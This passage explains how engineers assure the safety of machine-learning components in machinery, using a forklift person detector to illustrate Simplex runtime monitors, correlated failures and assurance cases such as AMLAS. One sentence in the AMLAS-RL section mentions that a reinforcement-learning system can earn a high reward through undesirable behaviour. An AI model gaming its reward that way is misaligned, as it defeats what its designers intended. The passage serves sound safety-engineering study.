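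The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) credits to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. She describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. For example, a program can sort a list with a fast routine that hasn't been proved correct, check the result, and fall back on a slow, proven routine if the check fails. Moving machinery is harder to protect because a bad command can't be undone once the machine has carried it out, so the safeguard has to act early enough to prevent harm.

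### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, which may contain learned components, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next check.
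3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes control.
5. Once the system has settled, the monitor can return control to the high-performance controller.

The third step depends on the distinction that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) draws between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. A forklift one metre from a worker is in an admissible state because it has not hit anyone, but the state is not recoverable if the forklift is moving too fast to stop within that metre.

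The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable region. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, designers shrink the region by a margin calculated from the fastest possible change of state and the time between checks. A system inside the smaller region at one check cannot leave the larger one before the next, so the backup always takes over from a recoverable state.

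Switching back from the backup controller also needs a rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to stay on the backup for a minimum time, because rapid alternation can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

Working out the recoverable region is the hard part in practice. The backup intervenes needlessly if designers underestimate the region, and the guarantee fails if they overestimate it. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some newer versions check each proposed sequence of commands during operation instead of calculating the region in advance. They use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

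### A laser scanner on the forklift

On the forklift, the backup is the brake and the monitor is a laser scanner with a short program. Suppose, with invented figures, that the truck travels at 2 metres a second, that braking starts 0.3 seconds after a detection, and that a loaded truck can lose 1 metre per second of speed each second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is

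*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres

If the scanner checks ten times a second, the truck covers another 0.2 metres between checks. The program must therefore brake whenever anything comes within 2.8 metres. A scanner that reliably detects a leg 4 metres away would allow a top speed of about 2.4 metres a second.

This calculation assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres a second, the Fraunhofer team's figure, covers another 3.7 metres while the truck reacts and brakes. That raises the necessary clearance to about 6.6 metres, which is beyond the scanner's range, so the speed limit has to fall to about 1.2 metres a second. If a worker can step out from behind a rack one metre ahead and stop there, the limit is about 1 metre a second.

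The speed is lower, but the safety claim no longer depends on the detector's miss rate. A large box that hides a worker's torso does not affect a beam at shin height. The scanner also has blind spots, and can miss a load that overhangs the aisle above the beam, but an engineer can identify these from a drawing.

### Railway practice

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways currently keep AI out of all safety functions. Railways use neural networks to predict faults in track circuits and in the machines that move points, and image recognition to find defects in wheel treads. The strictest safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to other functions. On the Copenhagen Metro, engineers assigned SIL 4 to speed control and to the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and SIL 3 to door management.

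The Alstom engineers cite obstacle detection on the track as an example of a function that does not use AI because lives depend on it. They point to the gap between model accuracy and permitted hazard rates, and add that even strong models remain vulnerable to inputs unlike their training data. They also note that the standards do not fully address AI, which makes compliance hard to assess.

They also distrust explanations of a network's decisions. Software can highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification, but this only approximates the model's reasoning. The paper concludes that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation today is to use a model designed to be understandable, such as a decision tree. It cites a 1991 rule-based expert system for interlocking as an example.

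The Alstom engineers want this exclusion to end, and one of their proposals resembles a Simplex switch. For some networks, engineers can calculate a certificate for each input, which guarantees that no alteration to that input below a certain size would change the output. When the certified size is too small, the system could trigger a fallback or call a human. But a certificate guarantees only that the output is stable, and a detector's output can be stable even when it misses a worker behind a box.

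### Why perception is hard to safeguard

Simplex works well when the monitor can check a proposed action against known distances and speeds. It is harder to apply to a person detector, because the output "no person ahead" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To check that output, the monitor would have to determine whether a person is ahead, which is the detector's task.

One response is to train a second model to predict the detector's misses, as Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). In the images that their monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people, up from 64.3% without the monitor. That is still far too many misses for the forklift, and the monitor would also need assurance because it is itself a learned component.

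Another response is to ask whether anything at all is ahead, instead of whether a person is. Perception Simplex, an adaptation that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe and extend, does this with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its non-learned algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

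where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.05 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the guarantee would reach 32 metres for an adult 1.7 metres tall, but only 4 metres for someone lying on the floor with a height of 0.3 metres. Designers then set the speed limit so that the vehicle can stop within the guaranteed distance for the lowest obstacle that matters.

Such a safeguard brakes for pallets, rack posts and other trucks as readily as for people. If harmless objects come within the forklift's braking zone five times an hour, and a person does once every 100 hours, the truck stops for objects 500 times for every stop for a person. A warehouse manager would soon want a smaller zone or a way to bypass the scanner.

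A simple safeguard can carry the whole safety claim only if the learned component cannot overrule it. If the learned detector can cancel the stop when it classifies the object as a pallet, a worker whom it mistakes for a pallet has no protection, and the detector again needs a miss rate below one in 10,000.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues try to recover some of the lost performance while keeping the guarantee. Their system has a learned layer that drives the vehicle and a verified safety layer that uses the lidar method. In Perception Simplex the safety layer can only order a full stop, whereas Synergistic Simplex lets the two layers exchange information.

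When a planned action breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint to the learned layer and requests a new plan. It accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. The proof for this link is short because every action the vehicle carries out has either passed the check or come from the backup. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup can always keep it safe.

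Through the other link, the safety layer gets the position of the lane boundaries from the learned layer. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and does not respond to anything farther away. This link is more unusual, because safety standards normally bar a safety layer from using outputs that no one can verify.

The proof permits this if the learned function is independent of the function that the safeguard protects, meaning that no information flows between them. Lane detection qualifies because it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor uses its output. An image-processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector does not qualify, since a single fault there could disable both the detector and its safeguard. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that use the detector's output, because these would create a loop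 that their model doesn't cover.

The safety claim also requires that the sensors work, obstacles are stationary or moving away, and the lane boundaries are correct. The researchers defend the last condition by comparing lane detection to brakes. They argue that every Simplex design assumes the brakes work, and that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. The comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers have failure rates for brakes, while lane detection is a learned component, so relying on it raises the original question of how to assure such components.

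The paper calculates what happens if lane and obstacle detection both fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a system failure directly, *f*₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault also corrupts the safety layer.

| Design | Probability of system failure when both functions fail | If *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
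| Learned layer alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 75% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 62.5% |

Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk in exchange for better performance and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. How much the added risk matters depends on how often both functions fail together. In their main test vehicle, one end-to-end network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so an unusual scene could plausibly affect both.

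The team tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each setting. They simulated missed detections by recording the vehicle's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the vehicle crashed in every run that used the learned layer alone. Both safeguards prevented every crash by stopping the vehicle, so it never reached its destination in these runs.

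When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed. The learned layer alone finished all ten runs, in about 10.5 seconds each. Perception Simplex finished one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex finished seven of ten, both in about 15 seconds. In a separate simulator, vehicles that could replan around a reported obstacle reached their destination in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment tested the two links together.

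The improvement from one run to seven is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain. Ten runs without a crash provide almost no evidence about a failure rate of one in 10,000, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The current proof does not cover the forklift, because people in a warehouse walk towards it.

### Whether protections fail independently

If the scanner meets the target by itself, the detector's failures don't affect the claim. Multiplying the scanner's miss rate by the detector's gives a much lower combined rate, but this is valid only if the two fail independently.

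Independence was also the main assumption behind an older technique, N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system compares the results. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* gives examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Other engineers proposed similar designs for shutting down nuclear reactors. Comparing results cannot detect an error that both programs make.

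Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Several programmers made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programs from different universities shared faults, and about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

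Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group produced several of the shared faults. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of inaccuracy. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce shared faults. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), later experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others also found correlated failures.

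Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate the shared failures.

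Redundancy still helped in Ron and colleagues' experiment, where letting every possible group of three programs vote reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 224 programming problems, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when a single model had written all three.

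### Shared errors between learned models

The AI agents in these studies wrote conventional programs, but learned components also share errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on the same images from a simulated drive and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, two detectors with different designs, were both wrong on 9.6% of objects. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 3.4%, based on the paper's figures for the pair. Two detectors from the same YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6%.

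Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for some models having the same developer. If the same is true of person detectors, combining them would bring less benefit as each became more accurate.

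Using different kinds of sensor reduces the overlap in failures but does not remove it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a learned camera detector with a learned lidar detector on real road scenes. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. Both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. The test was strict, requiring roughly correct positions as well as detection, so these rates are more useful for comparison than as absolute values.

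Such overlap arises because some inputs are harder than others for every detector. If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a separately developed detector misses it, then

chance that both miss = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. The earlier forklift detector missed one in 20,000 ordinary pedestrians and one in 50 box carriers. Box carriers made up 0.1% of encounters, so the detector missed about one person in 14,000 overall. Suppose a second detector has the same two miss rates, and that within each group the misses are independent. Both detectors would then miss about one person in 2.5 million. That is some 80 times the rate obtained by multiplying the overall rates, about one in 200 million, because nearly all the joint misses involve box carriers.

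A laser scanner and a camera detector differ far more than two cameras do, but they share the brake and may share a power supply. Dust can obscure both at once, and a rack can hide a worker from both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes frozen or delayed data, which can corrupt the inputs before the system combines them, and disturbances that combine with sensor wear. Such faults can look like ordinary clutter and escape detectors designed for single faults.

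### The cost of a common cause

The simplest way to allow for common-cause failures is to assume that a fixed share of each protection's failures defeats the other as well. If each protection misses a fraction *p* of demands and the common share is *β*, then

chance that both miss = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Suppose the scanner and the detector each miss one person in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss one in a million. If 5% of their failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, and the second adds less than one in a million. The table converts the results to hourly rates, assuming one encounter per 100 hours as before.

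| Common share | Encounters per joint miss | Dangerous failures per hour | Level that the rate would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3, at the edge of SIL 4 |
| 1% | about 91,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 5% | about 20,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 10% | about 9,900 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

The forklift would meet its SIL 2 target with a common share of 5% but narrowly miss it with 10%. A claim for the stricter SIL 3, based on the same two devices, would need a common share below about 0.9%. Adding a third protection would not help if the common causes defeated it too.

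A manufacturer who wants credit for both protections therefore has to justify a figure for the common share, which is hard to measure because joint misses are so rare. With a share of 5%, a fleet of 1,000 forklifts that each run 2,000 hours a year would produce about one joint miss a year. The manufacturer doesn't need this figure if the scanner and brake can meet SIL 2 without the detector and the warehouse accepts the lower speed and the unnecessary stops.

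## The view that each system needs its own argued case

A manufacturer that wants a truck to run faster than a conventional safeguard allows has to rely on the learned detector, and no standard specifies how much evidence is needed to justify that. Some engineers doubt that a general table could ever specify it. They want developers to argue in writing why the chosen measures are sufficient for a particular system in a particular use, and to link each step of the argument to evidence. The argument and its evidence form an assurance case, often called a safety case when it concerns only safety.

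Assurance cases are older than machine learning. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that interest in them grew considerably after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

### ExamAI's argument against tables

The German project ExamAI studied how to test and audit AI, including AI in industrial machinery. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), by two of the project's researchers, examines the tables in IEC 61508 that match development techniques to safety integrity levels (SILs). A committee could write similar tables for machine learning. To be consistent with the existing tables, its SIL 2 techniques would have to work as well for learned components as the current ones do for conventional software. But no one has stated how well the current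 techniques work, because the standard applies its numerical targets only to random hardware failures.

Holding learned components to numerical failure limits instead would rule most of them out. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures, while SIL 4 permits at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

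They also argue that the tables rest on an unwritten assumption that safety functions are simple. A light barrier stops a machine the same way every time, but a mobile robot that steers around people has to predict where they will go, which depends on many assumptions about its surroundings. If it finds workers with an infrared camera, for example, their body heat must be visible through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. Reviewers can look for such assumptions in a written argument.

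In place of tables, Adler and Klaes propose a standard outline for the argument. Developers first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's errors. For the model itself, they show that the probability of critical failures has been reduced as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability meets the target. Because the outline keeps the numerical target, the forklift's detector would still have to miss fewer than one person in 10,000, and its developers would still have to close the gap between that figure and typical error rates.

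ExamAI discussed the proposal with industry, German accident insurers, and workplace safety and standards bodies, and several practical problems came up. There are no objective criteria for accepting a case, so two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same one. A complete case needs details that suppliers may want to keep secret. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. A checklist takes less reasoning than a case, so it can be faster and cheaper. Manufacturers of industrial machinery had almost no experience with assurance cases at the time, although carmakers already used them heavily. The project recommended trial sites where companies could test the approach, along with public support for standards work.

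### A short case for the forklift detector

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic elements of an assurance case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim they support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds the defeater, a reason why a claim might not be supported.

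Suppose the top claim is that the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 people who step into the truck's path in this warehouse. The argument is that the claim holds if a test showed a low enough miss rate and the test was a fair guide to the warehouse. An invented case might break this down as follows:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed few enough people in the test | Results on encounters that the developers had never seen | The test may be too small to exclude a worse detector |
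| The test encounters resemble those in the warehouse | A comparison with a month of recordings from the trucks | The month may not include the busiest season |
| The testers counted every miss | A second person's check of a sample of recordings | Both people may overlook someone behind a load |
| The truck runs the model that was tested | Identical outputs from the truck and the test computer | A camera update may change the pictures |

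In the earlier example, the detector missed one in 50 people who carried a large box, and a new packing routine pushed the overall miss rate above the limit. A reviewer who questioned the second claim might find this weakness. At those miss rates, the detector stays within the limit as long as box carriers make up less than 0.25% of encounters. The manufacturer could add this 0.25% threshold to the case as a further claim, supported by regular counts from the trucks' cameras.

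### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers of learned components can follow a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published at the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give an updated account built around the same road-sign detector that Hawkins used to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template argument with their own evidence. On the forklift, the stages would look like this:

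1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the truck, the warehouse and the detector's role. They take the limit of one miss in 10,000 from the hazard analysis, without yet mentioning machine learning.
2. **Requirements.** They translate the limit into measurable performance, and into robustness against conditions such as dust and poor light. Experts or simulations check that a model meeting these requirements would also meet the original limit.
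3. **Data.** They set requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the pictures, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train several models, record the reasons for their choices in a log, and select one that passes the internal tests.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the model on difficult cases that the developers have not seen.
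6. **Deployment.** The team checks the model on the truck's own computer and sets up monitoring for use in the warehouse.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. In the last stage, developers often compress a model to fit a small computer, which can make it less accurate, so they have to repeat the verification tests on the final hardware. Monitoring can also reveal hazards that no one identified during design. When hospitals began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, its assurance team learned that the tool could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and the team had to revise the hazard analysis.

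*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence in a full application of AMLAS. This count does not measure the quality of each piece. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise measures for the safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence remains valid in use.

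### AMLAS-RL for reinforcement learning

A system trained by reinforcement learning generates its own experience, so it has no fixed set of labelled pictures to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such systems under the name AMLAS-RL. The data stage now produces a training plan, an internal test plan, and a verification plan that an independent team writes and keeps from the developers. Safety requirements describe whole sequences of actions, since a single action is often hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Developers must also document the reward function, the score the system learns to maximise, because a system can earn a high score through undesirable behaviour.

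Imrie and colleagues applied the method to a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached its goal in 60.8%, collided in 5.4%, and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

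The lower success rate could be due to chance in a sample of that size. The 50% rise in time spent in unsafe zones is harder to dismiss, and the random trials had shown no sign of it.

### From a system target to a model requirement

The second stage of AMLAS requires a numerical target for the model, derived from the target for the system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots look out for the signs anyway, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system, adjusts for the number of signs on a flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

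The neural network receives 12 images of each sign, and a simple program confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of failure on one image, and the failures are independent, then

chance of missing the sign = Σ (12 choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12

This reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the chance of missing a sign to about one in 20,000. He also calculates that a test needs about 26,400 independent images to show that the measured error rate is close enough to the true one.

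The same method applies to the forklift, whose camera takes ten frames of each person. If the truck brakes whenever the detector finds the person in at least five of them, the permitted miss rate per frame is about 14% for SIL 1, 9% for SIL 2, 6% for SIL 3 and 4% for SIL 4. From SIL 1 to SIL 4, the system target becomes a thousand times stricter, but the requirement on the model only about three times.

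This result assumes that video frames are independent. As with the stop-sign requirement, a detector that misses the same people in every frame could meet the per-frame figure and still fail the system target. Pai acknowledges that video frames are not independent, but considers the assumption acceptable for setting requirements, provided that testers do not rely on it when they verify the system.

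### Deductive steps and the search for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) object in *Assurance 2.0* that many steps in existing assurance cases only suggest their conclusions. They want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger claim must be true. The four claims in the forklift's case fall short of this standard because something they don't cover could make the test misleading. The forklift's developers would have to add a side claim that they have considered every way such a test can mislead, and support it with evidence. If they can't, they should state the gap in the case.

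Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

weight = [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. A detector that misses one person in 200 would pass the earlier 60-trial test about 75% of the time, and one that just meets the forklift's target would pass 99% of the time, so a perfect score has a weight of only about 0.15. A perfect score in 1,000 trials would raise the weight to 0.99. The weight of that same score would be only 0.05 if the alternative were a detector that misses one person in 5,000, twice the allowed rate. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting exact numbers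 on such judgements, but the example shows that the weight depends heavily on which alternative the developers want to exclude.

They divide defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording of a missed worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence does not establish the claim. The AMLAS-RL example contains an undercutting defeater. Its requirement limits the vehicle's time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the results give only an average of 15.5 across all missions, so many missions could have exceeded the limit.

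Developers record each defeater, then either show that it is mistaken or remove it by changing the system or the case. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a separate team could write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe, which would need only one strong defeater. The search ends when the developers have dealt with every known doubt and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This is hard to establish for a learned component because neither team may have thought of the most important failures.

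### Modular claims and renewed evidence at DNV

The Norwegian certification company DNV applies assurance cases to whole systems that contain AI, and its recommended practice for doing so is *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (RP-0671, 2023). According to a summary in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, the effects of an AI component can be understood only at the level of the system, and depend partly on how much authority the component has and how closely people supervise it.

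McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV found that a single assurance case for an autonomous ferry was unmanageable. It needed too many claims with too many connections, and some of the companies did not want to disclose all their details to the others. They divided the system into parts with contracts. Each contract guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold. For example, the ferry's motion planner helps keep a safe distance from obstacles, assuming another system reports the size and position of each one. Each contract has a module of the assurance case that justifies it, and other modules justify the links between one part's guarantee and another part's assumptions.

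The supplier of the forklift's detector could guarantee the miss rate, assuming that the lens is clean and that box carriers make up less than 0.25% of encounters. The warehouse would then guarantee both conditions. Reviewers would ask whether the detector could exceed the guaranteed miss rate even if both conditions held. They would also ask whether a condition could fail even if the warehouse kept its promise. For example, the warehouse might clean the lens every week, but dust might cover it within a day.

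DNV also wants assurance to continue for as long as the system is in use. Its March 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describes assurance as a continuous, adaptive process. In announcing the paper, DNV (2026) argued that a one-time check is not enough for systems whose models, data and operating conditions change.

DNV's *AssuranceOps* turns this into a procedure. A new model, new data, a new site or a reported problem triggers a review. The team identifies which claims the change affects, decides which evidence it can reuse, and replaces the rest. If the forklift's developers retrain the detector, the old test results no longer support the first claim in the case, but the evidence about the brakes remains valid. A new packing routine leaves the model unchanged but undermines the claim that the test resembled the warehouse. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching measured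 indicators to such claims, so that a rise in the number of people carrying boxes would prompt a review before anyone is hurt. The procedure does not specify how much new testing a changed model needs, which is a statistical question.

### How much is enough

With a table, developers at least know in advance what SIL 3 requires beyond SIL 2. McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid such levels because they think technology changes too fast for past experience to justify them. Reviewers instead judge directly whether the case is strong and objective enough. If they don't accept it, the work wasn't rigorous enough and the developers have to do more. Reviewers can take severity into account this way, but developers get little help in planning or pricing the work.

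Bloomfield and Rushby say that, for a lower level, developers can weaken the claims, accept less or poorer evidence, or dismiss minor doubts more readily. They advise against simply deleting a claim, because the remaining steps would no longer be deductive. Developers can also make a less strict claim with more confidence. For example, if they are 90% confident that a system meets SIL 3, further analysis might make them 99% confident that it does better than SIL 2.

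The forklift's figures can be used to estimate how much confidence in the assurance case each safety integrity level (SIL) needs. Suppose that the detector never misses anyone if the case is right, but misses one person in 200 if it is wrong. The expected miss rate is then the probability that the case is wrong, divided by 200. To keep that rate below one in 10,000, the probability must be below 2%, which is the limit for SIL 2. The limit is 20% for SIL 1, 0.2% for SIL 3 and 0.02% for SIL 4.

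If the case depends on 20 claims and the doubts about them add up, the average doubt per claim can be at most 0.1% for SIL 2 and 0.001% for SIL 4. Some claims, such as the claim that a truck runs the tested model, might reach the SIL 4 figure, but it is hard to see how anyone could be equally sure that a set of recordings represents a warehouse. An assurance case can therefore state a stricter target at each level, but the judgements supporting it don't become correspondingly more certain.

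### Bias, disagreement and confidence

Developers write an assurance case to show that their system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to use countercases and recorded defeaters, though they had yet to evaluate how useful countercases are in practice when they published their proposal. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes basing the argument on hazard analyses, because analysts carry these out to show that hazards exist. This helps less with learned components, whose causes of failure are hard to list.

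The ExamAI workshop's concern about disagreement can be partly addressed. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that different teams may write different cases for the same system, and that all of them may be acceptable if their evidence is strong enough. But this does not help when two auditors disagree about one case. Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could prescribe the first steps of the argument, so that every manufacturer has to establish the same main claims. Auditors could then at least identify the claim they disagree about, which is harder with a checklist because the disagreement can be hidden in the choice of items, but they would still need a way to settle it.

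A reliable measure of confidence could settle such disputes, but researchers have not found one. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway studied 12 proposed methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. By changing the examples the methods' inventors had used, Graydon and Holloway showed that every method could produce implausible results. According to Adler and Klaes, the study found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them when deciding which critical systems to use.

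Bloomfield and Rushby reply that deductive steps make the calculation much simpler. If the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each claim, so 20 claims at 99% each give about 82%. Because the 99% figures are still personal judgements, Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "high" and "medium". McGeorge and Glomsrud reject subjective probabilities because there is no objective way to assign them. Whether a case is good enough for SIL 2 therefore depends on who reads it and how free that person is to reject it.

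## The view that an independent assessor should have to agree

Developers are poorly placed to judge their own person detector. The assumptions that shaped the training pictures also shape the tests, so a situation that no one thought to photograph is likely to be missing from both. Every month of delay also costs the developer money. Some engineers, regulators and trade unions therefore want an independent assessor to have to agree before a dangerous machine goes into use. They also want the assessor to be more independent of the developer when the possible harm is greater, because a wrong approval does more damage at a chemical plant than on a pallet cart.

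Imrie and colleagues' study of a simulated delivery vehicle gives some support to this view, because the vehicle's failures appeared only when a separate verification team chose the trials.

### Degrees of independence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, after which the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The standard distinguishes three degrees of independence for assessors. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment, an independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has separate management and resources.

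The minimum degree depends on the possible consequences when the assessor is judging work such as the hazard analysis or the installation. For the design of the safety system itself, it depends on the SIL. The two scales run in parallel:

| Typical consequence | Level of the safety system | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | SIL 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Person or department |
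| Several deaths | SIL 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the standard favours the more independent one if the developers have little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is unusually complex or new. A learned person detector meets most of these conditions, so the forklift, with its SIL 2 target and the possibility of one death, would need to be assessed by an independent department. The assessor could still work for the truck's manufacturer. Even at SIL 4, a large company may use its own staff if they work in a part of the business with separate management and resources.

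### Limited and reasonable assurance

This table specifies who assesses a system, but not how much they have to find out. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error.

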